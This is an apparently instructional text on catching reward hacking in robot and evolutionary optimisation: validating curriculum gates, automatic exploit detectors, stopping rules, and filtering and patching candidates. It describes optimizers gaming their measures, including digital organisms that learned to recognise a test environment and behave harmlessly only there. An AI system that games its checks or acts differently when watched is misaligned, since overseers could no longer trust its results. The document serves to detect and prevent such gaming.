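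Bora's repair takes the largest error of any joint the motion moves and averages that peak over rollouts. A peak of 1.03 radians would have failed the 0.25 threshold. The repaired gate also tests the outcome directly. The lifted foot must carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the swing and reach a minimum height relative to the reference motion.

A stricter gate can be impossible to pass. At one point, Bora required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing. In the reference motion, the foot was in the air for about 59% of the swing at full size but only about 30% at half size, so a policy that copied the half-size motion perfectly would have failed. Playing the reference motion once at each level before training shows what the robot can achieve, and the threshold should be no higher than that.

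### A gate that never refuses

The faulty gate let the humanoid through seven times in a row. The rules allowed one increase about every 42 iterations, and the increases came 41 to 44 iterations apart, so the curriculum advanced as fast as a timer would have moved it. If $C$ means that the robot has the skill, and the gate passes every policy, then

$$P(C \mid \text{pass}) = P(C).$$

The engineer cannot tell from a pass whether the robot can lift its leg. Bora recommends logging the number of refusals and treating a curriculum with no refusals as unvalidated.

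A policy may pass every check because it is competent or because the gate is faulty. To tell which, the engineer can run the gate on a policy that clearly lacks the skill, such as one that stands still. If that policy passes, the gate is faulty. The same test works for a held-out check and needs only a few rollouts.

### Readings created by noise and timing

During training, a policy usually adds random noise to its actions to discover better ones. On Bora's humanoid, the foot-lift reading in the training log was 61% to 69% of its target, but without the noise the robot did not lift its foot at all. The noise moved the ankle's target angle by about 40°, compared with about 6° at the hips. This tipped the foot onto its toe and raised the foot's centre of mass, even though the foot still carried about 360 newtons, more than half of the robot's weight.

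Collecting more rollouts would only have measured the noise more precisely. The fix is to run the policy without exploration noise and count the foot's height only while the foot carries less than 1 newton. More generally, a check should use the version of the policy that will control the robot, including any randomness in how that version chooses actions.

A test of how well the humanoid recovered from pushes also gave misleading results, this time because every push came at the same point in the robot's stride. Pushes from one side that changed the robot's speed by 0.5 m/s knocked over 88% of the robots, while pushes of 2.0 m/s from the same side knocked over only 50%. Bora had reset all the simulated robots together and pushed them after the same delay. The test therefore measured how dangerous a push was at that point in the stride, and adding robots could not correct this.

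Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window. The table gives the percentage of robots that fell, averaged over four directions.

| Robot | Push of 0.5 m/s | Push of 1.0 m/s | Push of 1.5 m/s | Push of 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 0.6 m/s | 3 | 27 | 35 | 47 |
| Standing still | 10 | 38 | 44 | 62 |

Stronger pushes now caused more falls, and a large difference between left and right disappeared. Training had included pushes of up to 0.5 m/s, which fits the low fall rates in the first column.

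The length of the window matters too. If a stride takes 0.8 seconds, a one-second window counts a quarter of the stride twice and the rest once. A window of exactly one or two strides counts every part equally.

Bora's first summary of the push results was also misleading. The program looked for the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, so it reported a clean result even though another direction had a 38% fall rate. A claim that the robot survives pushes from every direction has to be based on the result from the worst direction. Neither this error nor the synchronised pushes resulted from optimisation, so even an untrained policy would need a careful test.

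### Automatic detectors

Nobody can watch every rollout, so researchers have tried to detect exploits automatically. Pan and colleagues' 2022 study of flawed rewards included a test problem called Polynomaly, in which a detector receives a trusted policy, known to behave acceptably, and has to decide whether another policy is exploiting its reward. Their simple detectors measured how differently the two policies chose actions, and none was reliable on every task. Detection is difficult partly because a much better policy also acts differently from the trusted one.

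In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and ran them on 15,247 rollouts from Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks. One detector compared the proxy reward with a measure of the true objective, and another tracked the correlation between the two. Others flagged unusual sequences of actions, impossible scores or changes to the reward calculation.

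*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* is the January 2026 revision of the study, which was first posted in July 2025. As the new title indicates, the revision also covers language models and detects gaming by stress-testing the evaluator. The figures below come from the July 2025 version.

Three experts independently labelled 2,156 rollouts and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The other 13,091 rollouts had no human labels, so the study counted one as hacking if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. Measuring the detectors' accuracy against these labels would be circular, as Shihab and colleagues acknowledge, so they calculate accuracy only from the expert labels.

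On the expert-labelled rollouts, the detectors found 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The experts had labelled 21.3% of these rollouts as hacking. Hacking is rarer in many real runs, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct there. The table applies the same detection and false-alarm rates to 1,000 rollouts.

| Share of rollouts that exploit the reward | Exploits found | Exploits missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
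|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 174 | 39 | 48 | 78% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 60 | 12% |

Some details of the study call for more caution. A panel of five experts agreed on the true objectives, which included energy efficiency for the simulated robots. A fast but wasteful runner would do badly on that objective, although many engineers would not call it an exploit. The study also reports that hacking appeared between the 200th and 800th rollouts of training. But if each of the five algorithms ran ten times in each of the 15 environments, the total of 15,247 rollouts allows only about 20 per run. The study must then have kept a small sample of rollouts, and it does not explain how it chose them.

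Reward hacking began gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in 9%. If those shares are roughly right, an alarm triggered only by a sudden jump in reward would miss most exploits.

The two most valuable detectors used the true objective. Removing either one lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from .80 to .76, a larger drop than removing any other detector caused. An engineer who can measure the true objective can plot it directly as a held-out check. Automatic detectors are more useful for choosing which of many runs and rollouts a person should watch.

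A stress test can be a useful monitor even without labels. The engineer changes something that should not affect the score and checks whether the score changes. In the drawer task, Luo and colleagues could re-render every rollout with the unnamed drawers back in their original positions, then score both versions. Logging the difference would show whether the policy was earning more and more of its reward from the wrong drawer.

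### The rise and fall of the true reward

Once a check shows that the true reward is falling, more training on the same proxy is unlikely to help. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised a language model against a reward model that had learned from a "gold standard" reward. The gold-standard reward rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued. The effect was weaker when the reward model was larger or had learned from more data.

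Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 cells. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward and blended it with the other to make proxies. As they optimised each proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Nobody had designed these rewards for a task, so we can't use this figure to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail.

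The explanation again treats a policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. The policy's expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward, so the reward defines the direction in which the return rises fastest. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

A search that starts inside the solid moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, this raises both. The search eventually reaches a face, where the probability of taking some action in some state has fallen to zero and can't go lower. It then has to continue along the face, which may lead away from the true reward. Each later face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the risk of lowering the true reward grows as optimisation continues.

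This picture leads to a stopping rule. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction, and suppose that the true reward's direction is at most an angle $\theta$ from the proxy's. In the worst case, the step is at an angle $\phi+\theta$ from the true reward, which falls if that angle is more than 90°. This is the same as

$$\cos\phi < \sin\theta.$$

The engineer can measure $\cos\phi$ from the proxy alone. With $\eta_i$ for the visit counts of policy $\pi_i$ and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ for the length of the proxy's direction, ignoring any part of the reward that no policy can affect, the rule is to stop at the first policy where

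$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert R_1\rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour. The table shows gains per unit of change along an invented path with $\theta = 30^\circ$ and both rewards scaled to length 1, so the threshold is 0.5.

| Stretch | Angle to proxy | Proxy gain | True gain, worst case | True gain, best case |
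|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Second | 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Third | 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The rule stops the search before the third stretch because the true reward might fall there. But the true reward might instead keep rising at a rate of 0.77, in which case stopping early misses that gain.

In the experiments, the rule always prevented the true reward from falling, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. Without the rule, the true reward fell in only about a fifth of the experiments, so many of the stops lost reward without preventing a fall. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

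The guarantee also depends on the angle $\theta$, which experts who can judge the true reward could help to estimate. If the true reward is further from the proxy than the engineer assumed, the policy may do as badly as it would without the rule. On a robot with continuous movements, there are too many visit counts to list, and estimating them from rollouts is slow and gives noisy results. The rule is more useful there as a reason to be suspicious when a policy keeps changing a lot while its reward hardly rises.

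### Stopping on a held-out check

Most engineers will find it easier to stop when a held-out check gets worse, but they have to allow for chance. If a policy succeeds in half of its rollouts, the success rate measured over 100 rollouts has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such checks has a standard error of about 7 points. With 512 rollouts in each check, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points.

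Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of showing a fall that isn't real, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating any check that shows a fall with fresh rollouts, and stopping only if the repeat shows one too, reduces the chance of stopping by mistake to about 5%.

The drawer-opening arm's success rate rose along with its wrong-object failures, so monitoring success alone would not have given a reason to stop training. Luo and colleagues point out that the usual sign of over-optimisation, a decline in the true measure, was missing. In a second set of runs, they compared each rollout before and after training from the same starting conditions. Training had turned 302 ordinary failures into successes and 189 into wrong-object failures.

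Even the wrong-object rate understates the problem, because it counts only rollouts in which the task failed, and the arm sometimes completed the task but opened both drawers. The last column of the table therefore counts every rollout in which the arm pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

| Reward used in training | Change in Robometer score | Change in success (points) | Change in upper drawer opened (points) |
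|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +.137 | +10.2 | +15.7 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | +.127 | +14.1 | +4.7 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +.062 | +13.9 | +5.0 |

The first two rows look almost the same in a log of the Robometer score. The distance from the starting policy would not have distinguished them either, because policies trained on Robometer ended about as far from it as those trained on rewards that did not increase the failure.

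A stopping rule for this task therefore needs a limit on the failure rate as well as a target for success. The limit can't be zero, because the arm opened the upper drawer about 5 percentage points more often even when its reward was the true outcome. If a trusted reward exists, a control run on it shows how much the failure rate can be expected to rise.

Wrong-object failures rose from the first checkpoint on, so going back to an earlier saved policy would have lost most of the gain in success without removing the problem. If an unwanted behaviour grows from the start of training, the engineer should stop the run and repair the reward. Choosing among saved policies makes more sense when results on the check first improved and then declined.

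## Filtering finished candidates and repairing what let them through

A search ends with a pool of finished candidates, such as the policies saved during a run or the last generation of an evolutionary search. Any exploits that monitoring missed tend to rank near the top, so the highest-scoring candidate is likely to be one of them. Filters test candidates on criteria other than the score. It makes sense to run the quick filters on every candidate and the slower ones on the few that remain.

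*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much computing time this order can save. A language model wrote new reinforcement-learning algorithms, and each had to train a policy before it could be scored. Every candidate trained for 50,000 time steps with one random seed. The more promising ones then trained for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best five for a million steps with three. Testing 230 candidates this way took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 if every candidate had been given the longest test.

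### Impossible physics and implausible designs

The filters that need the least computation use numbers the search has already recorded. Strgar, Matthews and colleagues (2024) used one in *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots*, while evolving simulated robots built from masses and springs. Each generation added 10,000 new bodies. The program trained a neural network to control each body over 35 rounds, and in each round it measured how far the robot travelled in four seconds. A robot's fitness was its best distance, so one round of faulty physics could have put it at the top of the ranking.

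The filter discarded a robot in either of two cases:

- Its score in some round was infinite or undefined, which means that the calculation had broken down.
- Its score changed by a very large amount from one round to the next.

The second rule was based on experience that large jumps tended to occur when the controller made the body mechanically unstable. An unstable body could record a long distance that no real robot would cover. On average, the filter removed 0.20% of the robots in a run, or roughly 20,000 out of about 10 million. Because the better half of the population survived each generation, even a few robots with falsely long distances could have left many descendants.

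Tall bodies that rocked until they tipped over passed this filter. Strgar and colleagues found them thirty years after Sims's work, and later generations of these bodies grew taller and fell further. The simulator had calculated the falls correctly, so there was no instability in the simulation to detect.

Limits on plausible designs can catch some candidates that obey the simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary search for lens systems, run by Gagné and co-workers, that produced a design twice as good as two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. The design met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a maximum thickness, because no optical designer would have considered such a lens.

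An engineer can collect such limits by asking a specialist for the largest believable value of each dimension, force, speed and power. The specialist should answer before seeing any results, because a high score can make an odd design look reasonable.

### Lucky scores

Suppose 20 candidates in a pool use a risky strategy that earns 100 points in 30% of rollouts and nothing in the rest, while a reliable candidate always earns 80. If each candidate gets one rollout, the chance that at least one risky candidate scores 100 is $1-0.7^{20}$, or 99.9%. That candidate would win despite averaging only 30 points. Running every candidate 20 more times would almost always put the reliable one first.

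Kapelyukh, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Spatial Reasoning for Robot Manipulation Using Generative Real-to-Sim*, measured this effect with their system, Simify. It builds a simulation of the objects in front of a robot from a single camera view, then searches for the best way to arrange them. Its tasks include stacking three objects into the tallest possible tower, building a structure that reaches out from a box without touching the table, and knocking over a bottle using other objects as dominoes.

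During the search, Simify adds random errors to each placement, because a real arm never puts an object down in exactly the right spot. After the last generation, it reruns every candidate several times with new errors and picks the one with the highest average reward. The table compares the full system with a version that skips those extra rollouts. Scores range from 0 to 100%, and each arrangement had 2,048 test rollouts.

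| Selection | Tower | Overhang | Dominoes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the search | 62.6 | 45.6 | 83.8 | 64.0 |
| Average of new rollouts | 82.2 | 85.9 | 94.3 | 87.5 |

In the domino task, one high-scoring arrangement balanced a bottle on a can so that it would tip towards the target, but this worked only occasionally. The extra rollouts favoured one in which the can rolled down a ramp. The larger the added errors, the more they favour robust arrangements over precise, risky ones.

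These tests used the same simulated objects as the search, so they show that the arrangements tolerate placement errors, but not that the simulation was accurate. Kapelyukh and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to the assumed mass and friction, especially in the overhang task.

An engineer faces a similar problem when choosing among the policies that one reinforcement-learning run produced. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of choosing. Some software returns the last policy, and some returns the policy with the best average over recent training rollouts, which may mix results from several versions of the policy. The third way is to pause training at intervals, run the current policy on five new rollouts, and keep the policy with the best average. In the paper's experiments, the new rollouts increased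 the resources needed for training by about 20%.

They trained policies on seven simulated control tasks with 30 random seeds each, and estimated the real quality of every policy from 500 separate starting states. They also measured how far the latest policy had fallen below the best one so far, on a scale where 0 means no fall and 1 means a fall to the run's average or below.

| Fall from the best policy | New rollouts beat last policy | New rollouts beat training scores |
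|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% |
| 0.75 or more | 100% | 92% |

When performance barely falls during training, the last policy is often good enough and the extra work may not be worthwhile. The study used one learning algorithm, so the percentages may differ for others.

The winner's average over its five new rollouts will still partly reflect luck. A fair estimate needs another set of rollouts, so Echevarrieta and colleagues kept their 500 starting states separate from those used for selection.

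If the finished product is a body design, a reward or a learning algorithm, the engineer has to test it by training again with new seeds, not just by running new rollouts. In one robot-arm task, an algorithm from the search by Li and colleagues scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 with three different seeds. Its average, 964.7, is 141 times the starting algorithm's score, although the arm learned almost nothing in two of the three runs.

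All these tests score candidates with the original reward, so they remove lucky scores but not exploits.

### A second calculation of the physics

Tests for a suspect simulator, such as halving the time step or switching to another engine, can also filter finished candidates. It is hard to decide how large a change in score should lead to rejection, because a legitimate gait's score will also change a little. Running a few trusted controllers under the original and changed settings gives a normal range. If they lose between 5% and 15% of their score and a candidate loses 70%, the candidate needs a closer look.

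Replaying a candidate under a second friction rule can be as informative as replaying it in a second physics engine. On flat ground, Strgar and colleagues used a rule that completely stopped any part of a robot that touched the floor, which they considered acceptable for that terrain. On slopes, the same rule would have let robots climb walls and ceilings, so for rough ground they wrote a rule that allowed slipping. Anyone with two such rules can replay a flat-ground winner under the one that allows slipping, and a gait that only works with perfect grip will lose most of its speed.

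### Watching the survivors

People can reject a result that no written rule excludes. Schoenauer used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. Lehman and colleagues recount that the results scored very well on a standard geological criterion. But the proposed rock layers were chaotic piles of angular blocks, and an expert who saw them said nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could accept them.

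Reviewers need the written description of the intended outcome, and hiding the scores from them helps. Mixing in known exploits and known good rollouts shows how often the reviewers make mistakes. When the candidates are programs, reviewers can also read them for reward hacking and for changes outside the permitted parts of the code, as Li and colleagues did with every winning algorithm.

A vision model can check far more videos than a person can, but it should not be the model that supplied the reward. In the drawer study, Robometer would have let through the same wrong-drawer failures it had rewarded in training. A different model may share the weakness, so asking it a narrow question, such as which drawer moved, is probably safer than asking whether the robot succeeded. A person can also check a sample of its answers.

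### A few trials on the robot

Tests on hardware are slow and can damage the robot, so they come last. They can also change the ranking of candidates substantially. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (Cully and Mouret, 2013) describes an experiment by Koos and co-workers with a four-legged robot. The controller that performed best in simulation walked 1.29 metres in ten seconds there, but only 0.41 metres on the real robot.

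Koos and co-workers responded with the *transferability approach*, which spreads a small number of hardware tests across the search:

1. Evolve controllers in simulation.
2. From time to time, run one of them on the robot and measure how much its behaviour differs from the simulated behaviour.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts this difference for controllers that have not run on the robot.
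4. Continue the search with two aims, a high score in simulation and a small predicted difference.

The resulting controller walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. This was 0.10 metres less than before in simulation, but 0.68 metres more on the robot. The search needed only 11 hardware tests alongside 200,000 simulated ones.

A behaviour can differ little between simulation and reality and still be the wrong one. A leaning tower, for example, would fall over on a laboratory floor much as it did in the simulator, so it could be rated highly transferable. Hardware trials therefore need the same written description of the outcome as any other test.

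It also helps to check that the robot moves for the expected reason. Strgar and colleagues built one of their evolved designs, which moved 0.6 body lengths in five cycles in simulation and 0.8 on a table. When they replaced one of its motors with a passive spring, the robot stopped moving forwards. With a 9-gram weight added at the front, it moved backwards. This suggests that the result depended on the evolved arrangement of motors, not just on vibration that would move any similar body. The researchers operated the motors by hand to imitate the simulated gait, so the trial tested the body and the movement but not the neural network.

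Tests on real hardware can also pass solutions that depend on the test conditions. Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip to tell two signals apart. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked perfectly, but only on that chip and at the temperature of the laboratory. Trying a controller on a second robot, on another day, would reveal this kind of dependence.

### What a leaking filter lets through

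A filter that catches nearly every exploit can still leave one at the top. Suppose that a pool of 1,000 candidates contains 20 exploits, all of which outscore the honest candidates, and that a filter has a *miss rate* of 5%, meaning that it accepts one exploit in 20. On average it lets one exploit through, which is about 0.1% of the surviving pool. But if even one exploit survives, it has the highest score. With $E$ exploits and a miss rate of $m$, the chance that the top survivor is an exploit is

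$$P = 1-(1-m)^E = 1-0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

If filters make independent errors, their miss rates multiply, so two filters that each miss 5% of exploits will together miss only 0.25%. The table gives the chance that an exploit ranks first in the same pool.

| Number of filters | Each misses 5% | Each misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 99% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 56% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 15% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.2% |

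Three mediocre filters do better than one good one here only because the calculation assumes they miss exploits independently. Suppose a second filter misses 80% of the exploits that the first one missed, because the two share a weakness. Together they miss $0.05 \times 0.8$, or 4%, of exploits, and the chance that an exploit ranks first falls only from 64% to 56%.

Filters that test for the same kind of gap share weaknesses. The table shows what each filter would probably do with three of the candidates described so far.

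| Filter | Leaning tower | Swimmer driven by integration errors | Lucky domino arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps in the training score | Accept | Perhaps reject | Accept |
| Repeated rollouts | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Finer physics | Accept | Reject | Perhaps reject |
| A person watching a video | Reject | Perhaps reject | Accept |
| Distance measured on hardware | Accept | Reject | Reject after several trials |

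Four of the five filters would accept the tower. Adding a single video would help catch it, but adding another physics engine would not. When there is time for only two or three filters, each should catch failures that the others miss.

The 64% figure also holds only if the filter's errors on the 20 exploits are independent. Evolution often produces near-copies, and a filter usually accepts or rejects them all. If the 20 exploits were identical, the chance that any got through would be only 5%, but all 20 would get through together, and discarding the winner would make another copy the winner.

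The miss rate is hard to know, but an engineer can estimate it by planting known exploits in the pool, such as scripted falls or recordings from earlier runs. If the filter rejects all of 20 planted exploits, the miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 rejections without a miss. Even then, new exploits may be harder to catch than the planted ones.

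Exploits are easier for a reviewer to find when they score highly. If all 20 exploits outscore every other candidate, a person who watches videos of the 50 highest-scoring candidates will see all 20 exploits, which make up 40% of the videos. A shortlist of 20 would contain only exploits, so the shortlist should be long enough to include some legitimate candidates, or the engineer should refill it after each rejection.

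### Valid solutions that look wrong

A stricter filter misses fewer exploits but also rejects more good candidates, and the ones it rejects may be the most original. Lehman and colleagues report that Hodjat was testing a system that evolves sets of rules when it produced solutions that seemed to have too few rules to work. Hodjat and his colleagues suspected an exploit, but when they tested a solution on every possible case, it was right every time. The evolved rules made use of the order in which the program evaluated them, so the solution needed fewer rules than a person would have written.

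Watson and Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light. Some reached it by spinning in loops instead of steering smoothly. A filter that required a fairly direct path would have rejected them, but the spinning robots worked at high motor speeds, where the standard design could not correct its course quickly enough. The spinning design also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to get stuck in corners.

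Numerical filters can also reject good candidates. Some of the best learners in the study by Strgar and colleagues got abruptly worse for a round or more before recovering, so a tight limit on jumps in the score would have removed them. Li and colleagues admit that their 50,000-step test can discard algorithms that start slowly but end up strong.

Automatic rejection is safest for a candidate that breaks a written requirement or a law of physics. If a candidate is merely strange, a filter can flag it for review by a person or a more thorough test, as Hodjat's team did. How much review is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Losing an odd gait matters little if 900 ordinary ones would all do the job.

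Rejecting a candidate matters less when the pool is varied. Cully and Mouret evolved an archive of several hundred controllers for a six-legged robot, each taking it to a different place. Their program saved a new controller if it took the robot far enough from where the saved ones did. A new controller that reached the same place as a saved one replaced it if it performed better. Strgar and colleagues also argue for keeping diverse designs, because no simulation is perfect and people find it hard to list in advance everything they want and don't want.

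In an ordinary evolutionary search, a successful exploit can take over the whole population, whereas in an archive that keeps the best candidate in each category, it takes over only the categories where it beats the existing candidate. This protects the intended behaviour only if the categories separate it from the exploit. If the archive sorts humanoids only by where they end up, one that slides on its hips will replace a walker that reaches the same spot more slowly. Also sorting them by how long each foot touches the ground would keep both. Saving a runner-up in each category is another precaution that adds little overhead.

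### Discard, patch or change the reward

After finding an exploit, the engineer can discard the candidate and take the next one. This is enough if good candidates remain and nobody plans to run the search again. But it does not fix the flaw that allowed the exploit, so another run may find the same exploit. It also fails when every candidate in the pool uses the exploit.

Patching the gap and rerunning the search addresses the cause, and sometimes one patch is enough. In the video game NERO, simulated robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and carried them up vertical walls. Lehman and colleagues report that after the developers fixed the bug, the robots went round the walls as intended.

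Krcah had more trouble getting virtual creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then scored each creature by how high its initially lowest block rose.

Some of the new scores were almost ten times better, and they again came from very tall creatures. He saw why only when he watched them. Each creature had a heavy head on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and turned over, which left the foot high in the air.

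Both scores grew with the creature's height, so the patch stopped tall creatures from scoring well by standing still but not by somersaulting. A better measure might have been the height of whichever block is lowest at each moment. A creature would then score only when every block was in the air, so an upside-down creature with its head on the ground would score zero. Creatures could still exploit that measure through simulator faults, such as the collision errors that threw Sims's jumpers into the air.

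Nobody can predict how many patches a search will need. Punch worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search produced an arrangement that violated a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

Before each rerun, it makes sense to replay every exploit found so far and check that it now scores lower than a clumsy attempt at the intended task. The new run should start from a policy or population that predates the exploit. Otherwise, a population of somersaulting creatures, for example, would start close to the old behaviour and might only need to adjust it.

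The engineer could instead add the successful filter to the reward, or apply it at every step of the search. This can work when the simulator measures the harm well, as with contact between a robot's body and the floor. But the filter then becomes another proxy, and the search will favour anything that passes it, including bad solutions it fails to catch.

Ofria was studying how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To do this, he needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

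The organisms' replication rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. This made them look harmless in the test, even though they copied themselves faster than their ancestors outside it.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This slowed the rise but did not stop it. Organisms that performed certain tasks copied themselves faster, and some now performed those tasks only at random. An organism that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

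Repeating the test might not have solved the problem. With ten repeats, an organism that performs the tasks half of the time would pass only about once in 1,000 attempts. But one that performs them 5% of the time would still pass about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$) and keep a smaller advantage. The eventual solution was to track copying rates along each family line in the normal environment and remove any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

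Ofria's filter deleted organisms that failed the test but did not reward those that passed. Because it ran during the search, the survivors still passed on whatever had helped them pass. GenProg, which repairs software by evolution, produced a simpler case. Its designers limited the processor time a repaired program could use, and some of the evolved programs slept forever, which used no processor time.

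### A check used once

A filter applied after the search has ended can't shape the candidates in this way unless its results lead to another search, which they usually do. The engineer rejects a winner, patches the reward, runs the search again and applies the same filter. After several rounds, the patched reward may be better at producing candidates that pass the filter than candidates that do the task.

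Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an exploit will pass by chance. Suppose that every search returns an exploit and the last filter misses 5% of them. If the engineer keeps patching and retrying until something passes, the chance that an exploit has been accepted by the 14th attempt is 51%.

One check is therefore worth saving for the end and using on a single candidate. The engineer should first choose the candidate and write down what counts as a pass, then run the check under conditions that played no part in the search or the earlier filters. For a walking robot, these might be a new floor, a second copy of the robot and judges who have not seen the earlier videos. The hardware tests in the transferability approach would not qualify as this final check, because their results guided the search.

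If the candidate fails the final check, what the engineer learns from the failure will influence the next version. The check then becomes an ordinary filter, and the next candidate needs a new final check. If the engineer prepares two or three at the start, there is no need to invent one under pressure to finish.

The number of trials limits what a pass can establish. If a robot shows no exploit in 11 independent trials, the exploit could still occur in up to 24% of rollouts, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper bound to 5% takes 59 trials without an exploit, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Few teams will run 299 trials on a physical robot, so to guard against a rare but dangerous behaviour they will still need to restrict what the robot can do during use.
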